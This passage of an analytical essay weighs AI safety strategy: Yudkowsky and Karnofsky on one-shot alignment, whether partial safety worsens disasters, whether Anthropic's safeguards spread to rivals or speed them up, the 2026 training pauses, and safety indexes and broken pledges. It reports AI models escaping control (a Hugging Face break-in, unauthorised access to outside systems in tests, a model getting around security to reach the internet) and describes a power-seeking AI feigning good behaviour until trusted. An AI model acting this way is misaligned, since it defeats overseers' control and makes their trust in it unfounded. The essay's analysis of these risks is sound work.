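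Another reason is that people may not get a second attempt. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* uses the history of space probes to explain why this makes a project much harder. NASA spent $813 million on the Mars Observer, tested it on the ground, and understood the physics extremely well, but lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because fuel had leaked into the wrong pipes during eleven months in space. Engineers designed the earlier Viking 1 lander so that they could fix mistakes by sending it new software. After it had worked for six years, a 1982 update meant to maintain its battery accidentally overwrote the instructions for pointing its antenna, and they never heard from it again. If the safety measures for a superintelligence only nearly worked, as the Mars Observer did, the superintelligence could still kill everyone.

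Yudkowsky doesn't think experiments on weaker AI remove this problem, because a weak system is in a different situation from a powerful one. Lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they would steal a billion. Similarly, an AI that knows it can't win has every reason to behave, regardless of what it would do if it could win.

Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he had tried hard but failed to understand why success should follow such a curve. As far as he can tell, Yudkowsky expects an advanced AI to pursue some goal ruthlessly, so that anything short of exactly the right goal leads to extinction. Karnofsky thinks this treats two kinds of failure as one. An AI could have goals its developers didn't intend without trying to seize power over the world. Similarly, most people have some bad desires, and some would like to rule the world, yet they hold down jobs and obey the law. He calls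 the more dangerous kind of failure "misaligned and power-seeking", a phrase from an earlier report by Carlsmith.

He also thinks that present training methods may not do much to encourage a desire for power. Companies mostly train their models on fairly short tasks, such as writing a piece of code. A model trained like that might resemble a career software engineer, who may have learned to cut corners and play office politics but probably isn't plotting to take over the world. Years ago Karnofsky expected companies to train AI by telling it to make money by any means, which would have worried him much more. He doesn't rule out that they will do so later.

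If roughly human-level AI systems are only somewhat misaligned, modest precautions could be enough to get useful work out of them. Karnofsky imagines huge numbers of them working at high speed and doing thousands or even millions of years' worth of research within a few months. They could study alignment, measure the risks, or invent ways for rival companies to verify that they are all keeping an agreement. So a precaution that would be hopeless against a superintelligence might still help people through the stage before it.

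But Karnofsky undermines part of his own case. He says that a power-seeking AI's best strategy would be to behave perfectly and wait while people put it in charge of more and more. If so, good behaviour from a capable model is weak evidence that it is safe. He also relied on the fact that researchers had looked for ambitious, power-seeking AI and, by July 2025, had found little. The break-in at Hugging Face a year later, and the unauthorised access by Claude models, make that finding less reassuring. A model that breaks into a computer system during a test is still very different from one that wants to rule the world, but neither incident fits well with the picture of an engineer who merely cuts corners.

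Yudkowsky's examples show that careful people can fail at a task they get to attempt only once, but not how much of what researchers learn from today's models will carry over to a superintelligence. One commenter on his essay objected that this is a question of degree and that the essay has no argument that could settle it.

Even if the threshold is real, people who don't know where it is should not treat small improvements as worthless. Suppose that survival requires between 1 and 100 units of safety work, with every number equally likely. Each extra unit then raises the chance of survival by one percentage point, although only the unit that reaches the threshold would change the outcome on its own. Only someone who is confident that the threshold is far away can dismiss partial safety. A person who thinks Yudkowsky is 80% likely to be right and Karnofsky 20% should still value partial safety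 about a fifth as much as Karnofsky does.

That calculation assumes that if Yudkowsky is right, partial safety is merely useless. It would change if partial safety did harm.

### Whether safety makes the eventual disaster worse

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2025), Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that partial safety might increase the total risk. They begin with a rock climber who is bound to fall sooner or later and asks a friend on the ground for some chalk. Because the chalk would improve her grip, she would fall from higher up and hurt herself more, so the friend ought to refuse.

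The three philosophers think that AI safety may be like the chalk. Their argument has four steps.

1. Sooner or later, an AI system will fail badly enough to kill at least 10,000 people.
2. On average, the more capable AI is by then, the more harm the failure will do.
3. Safety measures postpone the failure until AI is more capable.
4. People should not do what they expect to make the world worse.

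If all four steps hold, the most careful company could be the most dangerous one, because a careless company would have its disaster sooner, with a weaker system.

The argument doesn't require certainty that AI will fail. Suppose, for illustration, that carelessness leads to a disaster next year that kills 10,000 people, while precautions delay the disaster until AI is capable enough to kill 10 million. Even if the precautions had a 50% chance of preventing the later disaster for good, the average death toll would be 5 million, 500 times that of the earlier one. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can become reliable enough to escape this problem, because it always relies at some point on people who make mistakes. Safety also requires precision, which gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, whereas causing damage requires none. And even if safety and danger grew at the same rate,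 danger would sometimes get ahead by chance, with worse results each time.

These calculations stop at the first disaster, which is their weak point. If companies carry on after 10,000 people have died, the disaster that kills 10 million may happen anyway. The argument therefore depends mainly on how well people respond to warnings. Carelessness saves lives only if the small disaster is more likely to frighten people into preventing the large one than the precautions would have been to prevent it by themselves.

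Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to bomb a village, then a town, then a city, when only the village can be saved. They agree that we should save it, even though the first successful attack will then be a bigger one. But they argue that AI is different, because nobody can be sure that later disasters will happen anyway, and an early one might prompt people to take more care. It might, but that is a weak reason to leave people unprotected now. People can also be warned without a disaster. The break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody, but it frightened people enough to help bring about the summer's calls for a slowdown. A company that looks for dangerous behaviour and publishes what it finds can give the same kind of warning.

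The second step also fails for the most capable systems. Once a system is capable enough to kill everyone, making it more capable can't add many deaths. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that some fates may be worse than extinction. If, as Yudkowsky believes, the first superintelligence to go wrong would kill us all, delaying that failure is simply a gain.

The first step is also disputed. Svarc (2025) argues in *Defending Alignment* that a later paper by Cappelen and two others failed to show that extremely powerful AI would come into destructive conflict with humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied by defending their doubts about alignment, including the concern that AI systems will form goals that conflict with ours. The evidence from existing models is mixed. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) judges that models have become better aligned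 as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. The graphs are "fake" because they show the writer's intuitions. If this judgment is right, safety is improving but still falling behind what is needed, which is the situation the philosophers worry about.

The third step requires that safety measures allow AI to become more capable. Whether they do depends on what companies would do without them. An online commenter on the paper by Cappelen and colleagues remarked that developers seem to be rushing ahead even though they know of no promising way to align their systems. If companies would build more capable AI anyway, withholding safety measures would do no good.

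But Nielsen describes a case where safety work seems to have sped up AI development. Early chatbots were often offensive. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which researchers developed partly to make AI safer, made ChatGPT polite enough for the public to enjoy and for governments to tolerate. ChatGPT's success then drew enormous sums of money into AI. This technique is also Karnofsky's main example of a safety measure that companies copied, so it may have sped them all up. Nielsen fears that many of the people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction, or something nearly as bad, more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong.

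The argument applies to some safety measures much more than to others. Another commenter on the paper pointed out that it overlooks the measure Yudkowsky most wants, which is to stop. Unlike chalk, a pause keeps the climber from going any higher. Cappelen and colleagues make an exception for measures that make a disaster less severe as well as less likely, which they compare to handholds that a falling climber could grab. Strict limits on what an AI system can access might qualify, since they are meant to keep a failure small. Nielsen suggests asking whether work makes the AI companies more powerful or builds up protection elsewhere in society. Screening orders for genetic material clearly builds up protection elsewhere. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons are harder to classify, because they make an attack more difficult today but also let the company sell a model that it might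 otherwise have had to hold back.

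## Whether a safer company improves its rivals or speeds them up

An attacker can choose the least guarded AI model, so most of the benefit of Anthropic's filters against biological weapons depends on its rivals installing something similar. Amodei thinks a successful, careful company can start a race to the top, in which rivals adopt similar safeguards. His critics think rivals mainly copy Anthropic's speed. Both may be right. The evidence is hard to interpret because companies facing the same dangers, customers and governments often make the same change at about the same time without copying one another.

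### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other frontier AI company had a safety framework. Two years later, thirteen organisations had one, including Nvidia, xAI and the Shanghai AI Lab, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the research institute GovAI (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic often points to this spread as evidence that the race to the top works, but governments were also pressing for frameworks at the same time.

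| Company | First framework | Time after Anthropic's | Government pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 months | Britain had asked companies for their safety policies before its November summit |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 months | A second summit opened in Seoul a few days later |
| Meta, Microsoft, Amazon | February 2025 | 17 months | Companies had accepted this deadline at Seoul |

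OpenAI is the most likely case of direct copying. In October 2023, about five weeks after Anthropic published its policy, OpenAI announced that it was writing a similar one. But the evaluation group METR, then called ARC Evals, had helped Anthropic with its policy and was urging other companies to write their own. Because METR and the British government were both asking for such policies, OpenAI might have produced one that winter even if Anthropic had not gone first.

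The later frameworks are easier to explain, because sixteen companies had promised at Seoul to publish one before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs that month. They would probably not have published so close together if they had been responding mainly to Anthropic's success with recruits and customers.

Anthropic may still have influenced them indirectly. Companies that made the Seoul promise agreed to decide what level of danger would be intolerable and what they would do if a model approached it, much as Anthropic and OpenAI had already done. Officials can more easily ask for something that two companies have shown to be possible. But this influence would have come through governments, not the market pressure that Amodei describes. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework, so a company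 that has one may just be obeying the law.

A company can also copy the document without being as cautious. Williams and colleagues point out that Meta treats a model as critically dangerous only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe that would not happen without it. Under that test, a dangerous model might avoid that label because a competitor already offers one just as dangerous.

### Which safeguards rivals adopted

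OpenAI could learn from Anthropic's published research on biological weapons filters, but it would probably have built some kind of filter anyway. Anthropic published the research early in 2025 and switched its filters on that May. In July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with a two-stage filter for dangerous biology, but it had already put a monitor for biological and chemical weapons on two of its models in April. Both companies' models were approaching the same level of skill in biology, and both had promised protection at that level.

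Anthropic has a somewhat better claim to have spread the practice of training models on written principles. It described its method, Constitutional AI, in December 2022 and published the principles in May 2023. OpenAI published a comparable document, the Model Spec, in May 2024, though no law required it to. However, Google DeepMind had trained a chatbot called Sparrow to follow written rules before Anthropic's paper appeared. Every company also has a commercial reason to use written principles, because they make a model's behaviour more predictable for paying customers.

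The clearest case of copying came in September 2026, when Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. These are outsiders with offices, access badges and company laptops who check whether the company follows its safety practices. Huamani and Chan reported that Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. He was responding to a rival's specific proposal, and no law required him to accept it. But Anthropic had only made a promise, and Altman made his own while Congress was under pressure to regulate the industry.

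Rivals therefore adopt some of the same measures as Anthropic. They seem most willing when a measure helps the product or a government is already asking for it, and it is hard to find a burdensome safeguard that spread without either incentive.

### Whether staff and customers reward safety

Amodei's theory depends on people preferring to work for and buy from a careful company. He says his recruits influence the companies they turn down, but he gives no figures for that influence.

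The best public figures on recruitment come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks technology workers' careers. It reported in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's staff stayed for at least two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. So Anthropic was winning the competition for staff, though Google DeepMind's retention was almost as high.

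These figures don't show why people moved. Anthropic was growing quickly, its shares were rising in value, and programmers liked its models, so even an engineer who cared nothing about safety had good reasons to join. To separate the motives, researchers would have to ask people with offers from several companies why they chose as they did, and the answers might still mislead. Mowshowitz suspects that candidates mention a responsible practice partly because Anthropic hires people who fit its culture. The company they turn down could then get a false impression of what recruits want. He thinks the effects are usually good, since a mistaken belief that recruits care about safety may still make a company safer.

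Customers had an unusually clear chance to reward a company in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government responded by calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

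Claude became the top free app in Apple's American store that weekend. Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app use, found that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT about four times as often on 28 February as they had the day before. OpenAI said its contract had ruled out mass surveillance and autonomous weapons from the start. But a few days later Altman admitted that the deal had looked opportunistic, and OpenAI added clearer wording against spying on Americans.

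This is close to what Amodei's theory predicts. A company accepted a loss, the public noticed, and a rival moved towards its position. It also shows how limited the effect can be. The Pentagon still got a frontier model from a company that was willing to sign. A burst of downloads brings in little money, and most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. Its annualized revenue rose from about $14 billion in February to more than $30 billion in early April, so business customers clearly hadn't left, but they were mostly paying for a model that writes good code.

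The public was also responding to a dispute about surveillance and weapons, which people can easily picture. Nobody has seen customers switch in large numbers because one company had better protection against a model that conceals its goals. When Anthropic's safeguards affect customers directly, as the biology filters do, those who notice tend to complain.

### Clauses that let safeguards fall

A company might also lower its safeguards if a rival released an equally capable model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) judged the danger of their own models partly by comparison with competitors' models.

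OpenAI and Anthropic both defend their clauses with roughly this argument: a company should consider marginal risk, the danger its model adds to what already exists. If a terrorist can get the same help elsewhere, the argument goes, one company's refusal protects nobody. But the practice is odd by the standards of other industries. Williams and colleagues write that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

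Anthropic was also early to make exceptions for what rivals do. Its 2023 policy let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting the government. In October 2024 it broadened the exception to cover any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, and promised to press the American government to regulate if it used the exception. Google DeepMind added a clause about its competitors in February 2025, and OpenAI followed in April. Nobody has shown that either company took the idea from Anthropic, but the timing is about as consistent with copying as it is for the frameworks themselves. Anyone who credits Anthropic with the spread of frameworks should therefore consider whether it also helped spread this exception.

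To use such a clause safely, a company must know that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own, that the rival's protections are weaker, and that lowering its own protections would not noticeably increase the total danger. Companies find it hard to judge how dangerous even their own models are, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. For a rival's model, a company may have only public tests and marketing to go on, and rivals keep some of their protections secret.

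The more rivals a company has, the more likely it is to lower its safeguards because of a mistake, since it needs to misjudge only one rival to justify doing so. Suppose it watches six rivals and has a 10% chance, for each one, of wrongly concluding that it is equally dangerous and less protected. If the mistakes are independent, the company has about a 47% chance of making at least one.

Even if a company judges its rival correctly, the total risk may still rise. Williams and colleagues give the example of chatbots that harm users' mental health, a danger that grows with the number of people using an unprotected model. If a company with 10 million users dropped a safeguard and two companies with 500 million users each then did the same, the number of people exposed would rise about a hundredfold. Someone could also combine two models with slightly different strengths to do damage they couldn't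 do with either one alone. The companies' reasoning is most convincing when a capable attacker needs only one capable model.

Safeguards could then fall across the industry in either of two ways.

- They could fall suddenly. If five companies have similar clauses and a sixth releases a dangerous model without protection, all five may relax their own safeguards at once. The least careful company would in effect have set the standard for everyone.
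- They could also fall in small steps. If each company accepts a risk 5% higher than the worst one already on the market, and others then measure themselves against that company, the risk doubles after about 14 steps, although nobody ever took a step that looked large.

OpenAI has promised to stay more protective than the rival it is responding to, and to announce any change. That makes a collapse in safety standards less likely, but several companies could still end up with safeguards only slightly better than the worst company's. Google DeepMind, by contrast, removed a sentence in September 2025 that made its safety measures depend on what other companies did, though it kept a narrower exception for security. These clauses only permit companies to weaken their safeguards. They show that careful companies have prepared to do so if careless ones do, which is weaker evidence of a race to the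 bottom than a case where it happened.

### Whether Anthropic has made the race faster

The rivalry may have sped up AI even while Anthropic was holding back the first Claude. Karen Hao has reported that OpenAI's leaders decided to release ChatGPT in November 2022 partly because they had heard that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. If Hao's account is right, the rumour of a competitor helped hasten the release of the product that started the commercial boom.

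Since then Anthropic has competed openly. In February 2025 it released Claude Code, a tool that lets its models write and run software. OpenAI released a similar tool in April, and Google did in June. By comparison, Meta took 17 months to follow Anthropic with a safety framework. In February 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released major new coding models within minutes of each other.

These dates show that companies watch each other closely, but not that Anthropic made AI arrive sooner. OpenAI had trained a model to write code by 2021, and all three companies could see that programmers would pay for one. They may have developed their coding tools independently, just as they may have developed their biology filters independently. People who doubt that Anthropic's safety work changed its rivals therefore have similar reason to doubt that its products sped them up.

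The investment is harder to dismiss. Anthropic's first funding round raised $124 million, while its stock market listing on 19 November 2026 raised $81 billion, which Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, calls the largest initial public offering on record. Karnofsky argues that most of the money would go to less careful companies if Anthropic did not exist, and some of it surely would. But buying existing shares in a company like Alphabet gives the company no new money to spend, while buying shares in a new listing does, so at least part of the $81 billion probably adds to what the industry can spend on AI. Anthropic had also told investors that its potential market was worth more than $30 trillion, which Karpf cites as evidence that the company was winning the race it wanted to slow down.

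Anthropic is accelerating its own work. METR examined the company's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought much of the acceleration came from AI itself. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company, and that some of them argue it has pushed the whole industry towards AI that builds better AI. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters to call for a ban on the practice.

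Amodei accepts that a company in the lead speeds up the field, but he thinks the improvement in rivals' safety is worth it. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards both safer practices and superintelligence. He considers even the best safety practices on offer woefully inadequate, so he doesn't think the trade is worthwhile. He adds that Amodei says a company can improve its rivals' safety from second place, which weakens the case for being first.

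The improvement in rivals' safety practices is also easier to observe than the acceleration. Companies have published their safety measures since 2023, whereas measuring the acceleration would require knowing how capable AI would be today if Anthropic had never existed. People may therefore credit Anthropic with the improvement and ignore the acceleration, which could be large even though it is hard to measure.

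### The calls for a slower pace in autumn 2026

OpenAI, which many people consider the less careful of the two companies, was the first to slow its training. *The Pacing of the Frontier* recounts that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, the company discovered it had spent months training models that had access to what was effectively a shared message board. Early tests also suggested that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's own safety framework. OpenAI cited both as signs of growing risk in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August.

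Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that during the slowdown, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for customers. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while smaller runs continued.

In early September, OpenAI was asking for the whole race to slow down. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported this in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. At a staff meeting that week, Altman raised the idea of a voluntary joint pause with rival companies. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, was unimpressed. By then OpenAI had launched Astra, and demand was so heavy that the company had stopped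 accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company short of computing power has a practical reason to favor a pause.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown a large group of AI agents attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet. Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, then coordination among companies in democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first, and he wrote that some forms of coordination would need legal help from the government.

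Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed the essay within nine hours. Berkowitz notes that Musk had not joined previous industry-wide calls for a slowdown, though he had signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. Hassabis was more guarded and wrote that "the details need working through". Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that Altman accepted that putting safety first would require sacrifices, but thought them worth making to keep the public's confidence.

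Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, SpaceXAI, in a federal court in California. They say the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to develop AI more slowly than they would have if they were competing, which gives subscribers less for their money (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Their evidence for an agreement is largely Amodei's essay and the public replies to it. They don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

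Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman thought OpenAI could start without one. Both positions are reasonable, because a company may slow down alone without permission, while a joint limit on training is the kind of agreement that antitrust law exists to prevent. The suit gives companies a real reason to hesitate over a joint slowdown, though companies that never wanted one can also use it as an excuse.

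OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models again in September, after an internal model got around its security and gained access to the internet. At the end of the month, six companies signed an accord on superintelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards among the accord's terms. The accord has no legal force (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

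Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading. Amodei makes clear in his essay that the company delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. It moved the start "by at least six weeks, from November to January" and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Some reports, including Nolan's headline, instead describe a pause in the release of its next model. A late start will probably mean a late release, but Amodei didn't promise one, and the company could recover some of the time by shortening later stages. The current Claude models remain available, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

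Amodei wrote that no safety incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and it was moving more than 100 technical staff from building models to safety and security work. That transfer may slow the company more than the six weeks do. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it in research on improving later models.

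The company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened and closed 15.9% higher. This doesn't show that investors were rewarding caution, because they may have been excited by rumours that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Still, the rise is evidence against the assumption that shareholders will always object to a delay. It also makes the delay look less like a sacrifice, at least for shareholders.

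### Whether rivals want to slow down

Karnofsky's case for staying in the race assumes that many of Anthropic's competitors don't want to slow down, so that a careful company would achieve little by stopping. By early December no rival had announced a delay in response to Anthropic's. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the company wanted others to follow but named none that had. Only a few days had passed, which is very little time to rearrange training. On 30 November OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI did not announce a new delay with this proposal.

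OpenAI's earlier pauses are better evidence than any of the September endorsements. It held back its largest training run while competing with a company that, by Karpf's account, was beating it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) notes that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. So the claim that Anthropic's rivals won't slow down is false for at least one of them. But OpenAI paused after its own models had escaped its control, and it would have had to repair its security whatever it thought about the race. The pause therefore doesn't show that OpenAI wants to develop AI more slowly.

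There is little evidence about Musk and Hassabis beyond their own statements. Musk's statement counts somewhat against Karnofsky's prediction, but it does not show what he would give up.

Anthropic's own conduct fits the view that the companies are in a coordination problem. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a significantly more powerful model to improve the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. It would apparently accept a wait four to six times as long if its competitors had to wait too, as a company would if it preferred a slower race but feared losing.

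Outsiders can't yet confirm that the six-week delay changed anything. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one person asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a set of models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of their training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that faking such a public statement would be dangerous, because someone inside the company would expose it. The embedded evaluators are better placed to find out, if Anthropic shows them its original schedule and lets them publish what they learn.

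The order of events also can't show that Anthropic's example made OpenAI more careful. OpenAI began slowing its training in August, before Amodei's first essay and more than three months before Anthropic announced its own delay. If either company influenced the other's decision to hold back a training run, OpenAI is more likely to have influenced Anthropic.

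## Whether AI companies keep their safety promises

Anthropic says it will delay pretraining beyond January if its safety work isn't ready, but no law requires it to. Whether to rely on that statement depends partly on how well AI companies have kept earlier promises. Some companies have a much better record than others, and the same company often keeps one kind of promise but drops another.

### How far apart the companies are

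The Future of Life Institute compares companies in its AI Safety Index, which it publishes about twice a year. Its staff collect evidence from company documents, research papers, news reports, outside tests and a survey they send to each company. They sort this evidence under 37 indicators, such as whether a company publishes its whistleblowing policy. The indicators cover six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

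Seven outside experts then grade the companies against absolute standards, so every company could get an A. Each expert grades only some of the domains and decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages the experts' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain grades. An A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F 0.

The table shows overall scores since the first edition, which covered six companies in late 2024.

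| Company | Late 2024 | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 | Overall grade, 2026 | Existential safety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 0.65 | F | F |
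| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 | F | F |

Three companies are well ahead of the rest. The institute's December 2025 press release, *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*, described a "growing divide" between them and the others. The gap between third and fourth place grew from 0.53 points in summer 2025 to 0.69 a year later. The leaders' scores are closer than their letter grades suggest, since OpenAI missed a C+ by only 0.02 points. Anthropic leads in five of the six domains, but its highest grade is a B+, for information sharing.

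xAI fell furthest in the past year. The experts found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and cited reports that Grok had produced sexual images of children on a large scale. The company also failed to answer the survey for the first time since the index began.

All the leaders have improved since 2024, but Anthropic made almost all of its gain before summer 2025. Small differences between editions don't mean much, because the institute has changed the indicators and the panel.

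### What the grades measure

The experts mostly judge what companies have written down and chosen to reveal. The institute admits that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true. It can't assess how well a company protects its models from theft, for example, because companies rarely publish the details. A company that writes thorough documents will therefore do better than an equally careful one that says little.

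The experts, whose evidence ran to 3 June 2026, considered OpenAI the best at assessing risks. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had reached outside systems without permission during tests (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *AISN #79*, 2026). A good grade for testing evidently doesn't guarantee that the tests are safe. But counting incidents would also be misleading, because companies that test a lot and publish what they find will disclose more incidents than companies that do neither.

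Measuring how the models behave would be a better check. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that leading models differ greatly when they act as autonomous agents, and that open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, did worst. Mistral, which releases its models this way, had complained to Axios that the index penalises companies for doing so, and argued that its customers can build in whatever safety controls they need. But if open-weight models also behave worse, missing paperwork does not fully explain their makers' low grades.

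The institute also campaigns. Besides its 2023 letter asking for a pause, it organised a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. Two of the 37 indicators are whether a company has endorsed that statement and whether it answered the institute's survey. One of the seven experts, Sneha Revanur, is the founder and president of Encode, where Nathan Calvin works.

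These leanings probably lower every company's grades, especially for existential safety, more than they change the companies' ranking. Z.ai's chief executive signed the superintelligence statement, but his company still got an F for existential safety and a D for information sharing. Researchers using a different method a year earlier also put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the top.

The index is a poor guide to whether a company keeps its promises. Anthropic scored 2.64 in summer 2025 and 2.66 a year later, even though it had dropped the best-known promise in its safety framework in between. Finding out requires comparing each promise with what the company did afterwards.

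### Promises to governments

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have people try to break their models before release, to protect the models from theft and to report publicly on what the models can and cannot do.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues used the wording of the eight commitments to write 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on each indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

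The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promises, because the researchers gave a zero whenever they couldn't find enough public evidence, and the companies had promised to publish only some of what they did.

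The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. The average score was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. At least one company had publicly met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably have said more, although some secrecy about security is sensible and some of these companies hardly develop models of their own.

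The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, with an average of 34%. Secrecy can't explain that result, since a company has to advertise a reward for it to attract anyone.

By contrast, every company reported what its models can do, which also serves as marketing. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated images and sound, but many of them earned those points automatically because they didn't make models that generate either.

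Companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' practices already fit the commitments. If so, a high score may show only that a company promised to do what it was already doing.

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, and the number later rose to 20. An early, undated count in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 that had published one and six that had not. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its devices. According to the Future of Life Institute, Z.ai and Mistral still had not published a framework by summer 2026.

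Most signatories therefore did write a safety framework. But they also promised in Seoul to halt models that present extreme risks, a commitment that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio particularly welcomed at the time, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause. Halting a model could make a company lose its place at the frontier, while publishing a framework takes some staff time.

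### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's pledge has the longest history. The 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy consisted mainly of promises to have certain protections in place if a model could do certain dangerous things. The company called these sets of protections AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 applied to the models of the time. ASL-3 required stronger protection against theft and misuse for more dangerous models, such as those that could help people make biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, planning to fill in the details as it learned more.

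PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the most important sentence, in which Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures fell behind. This was firmer than most companies' promises, but the word "implicitly" left room for argument. Anthropic could also revise the policy at any time, and from the beginning the policy included an exception for rivals' actions.

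Anthropic faced its first serious test in May 2025, when it applied the ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4, as it had promised. Shortly beforehand, however, it had made part of that promise easier to keep by narrowing the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders.

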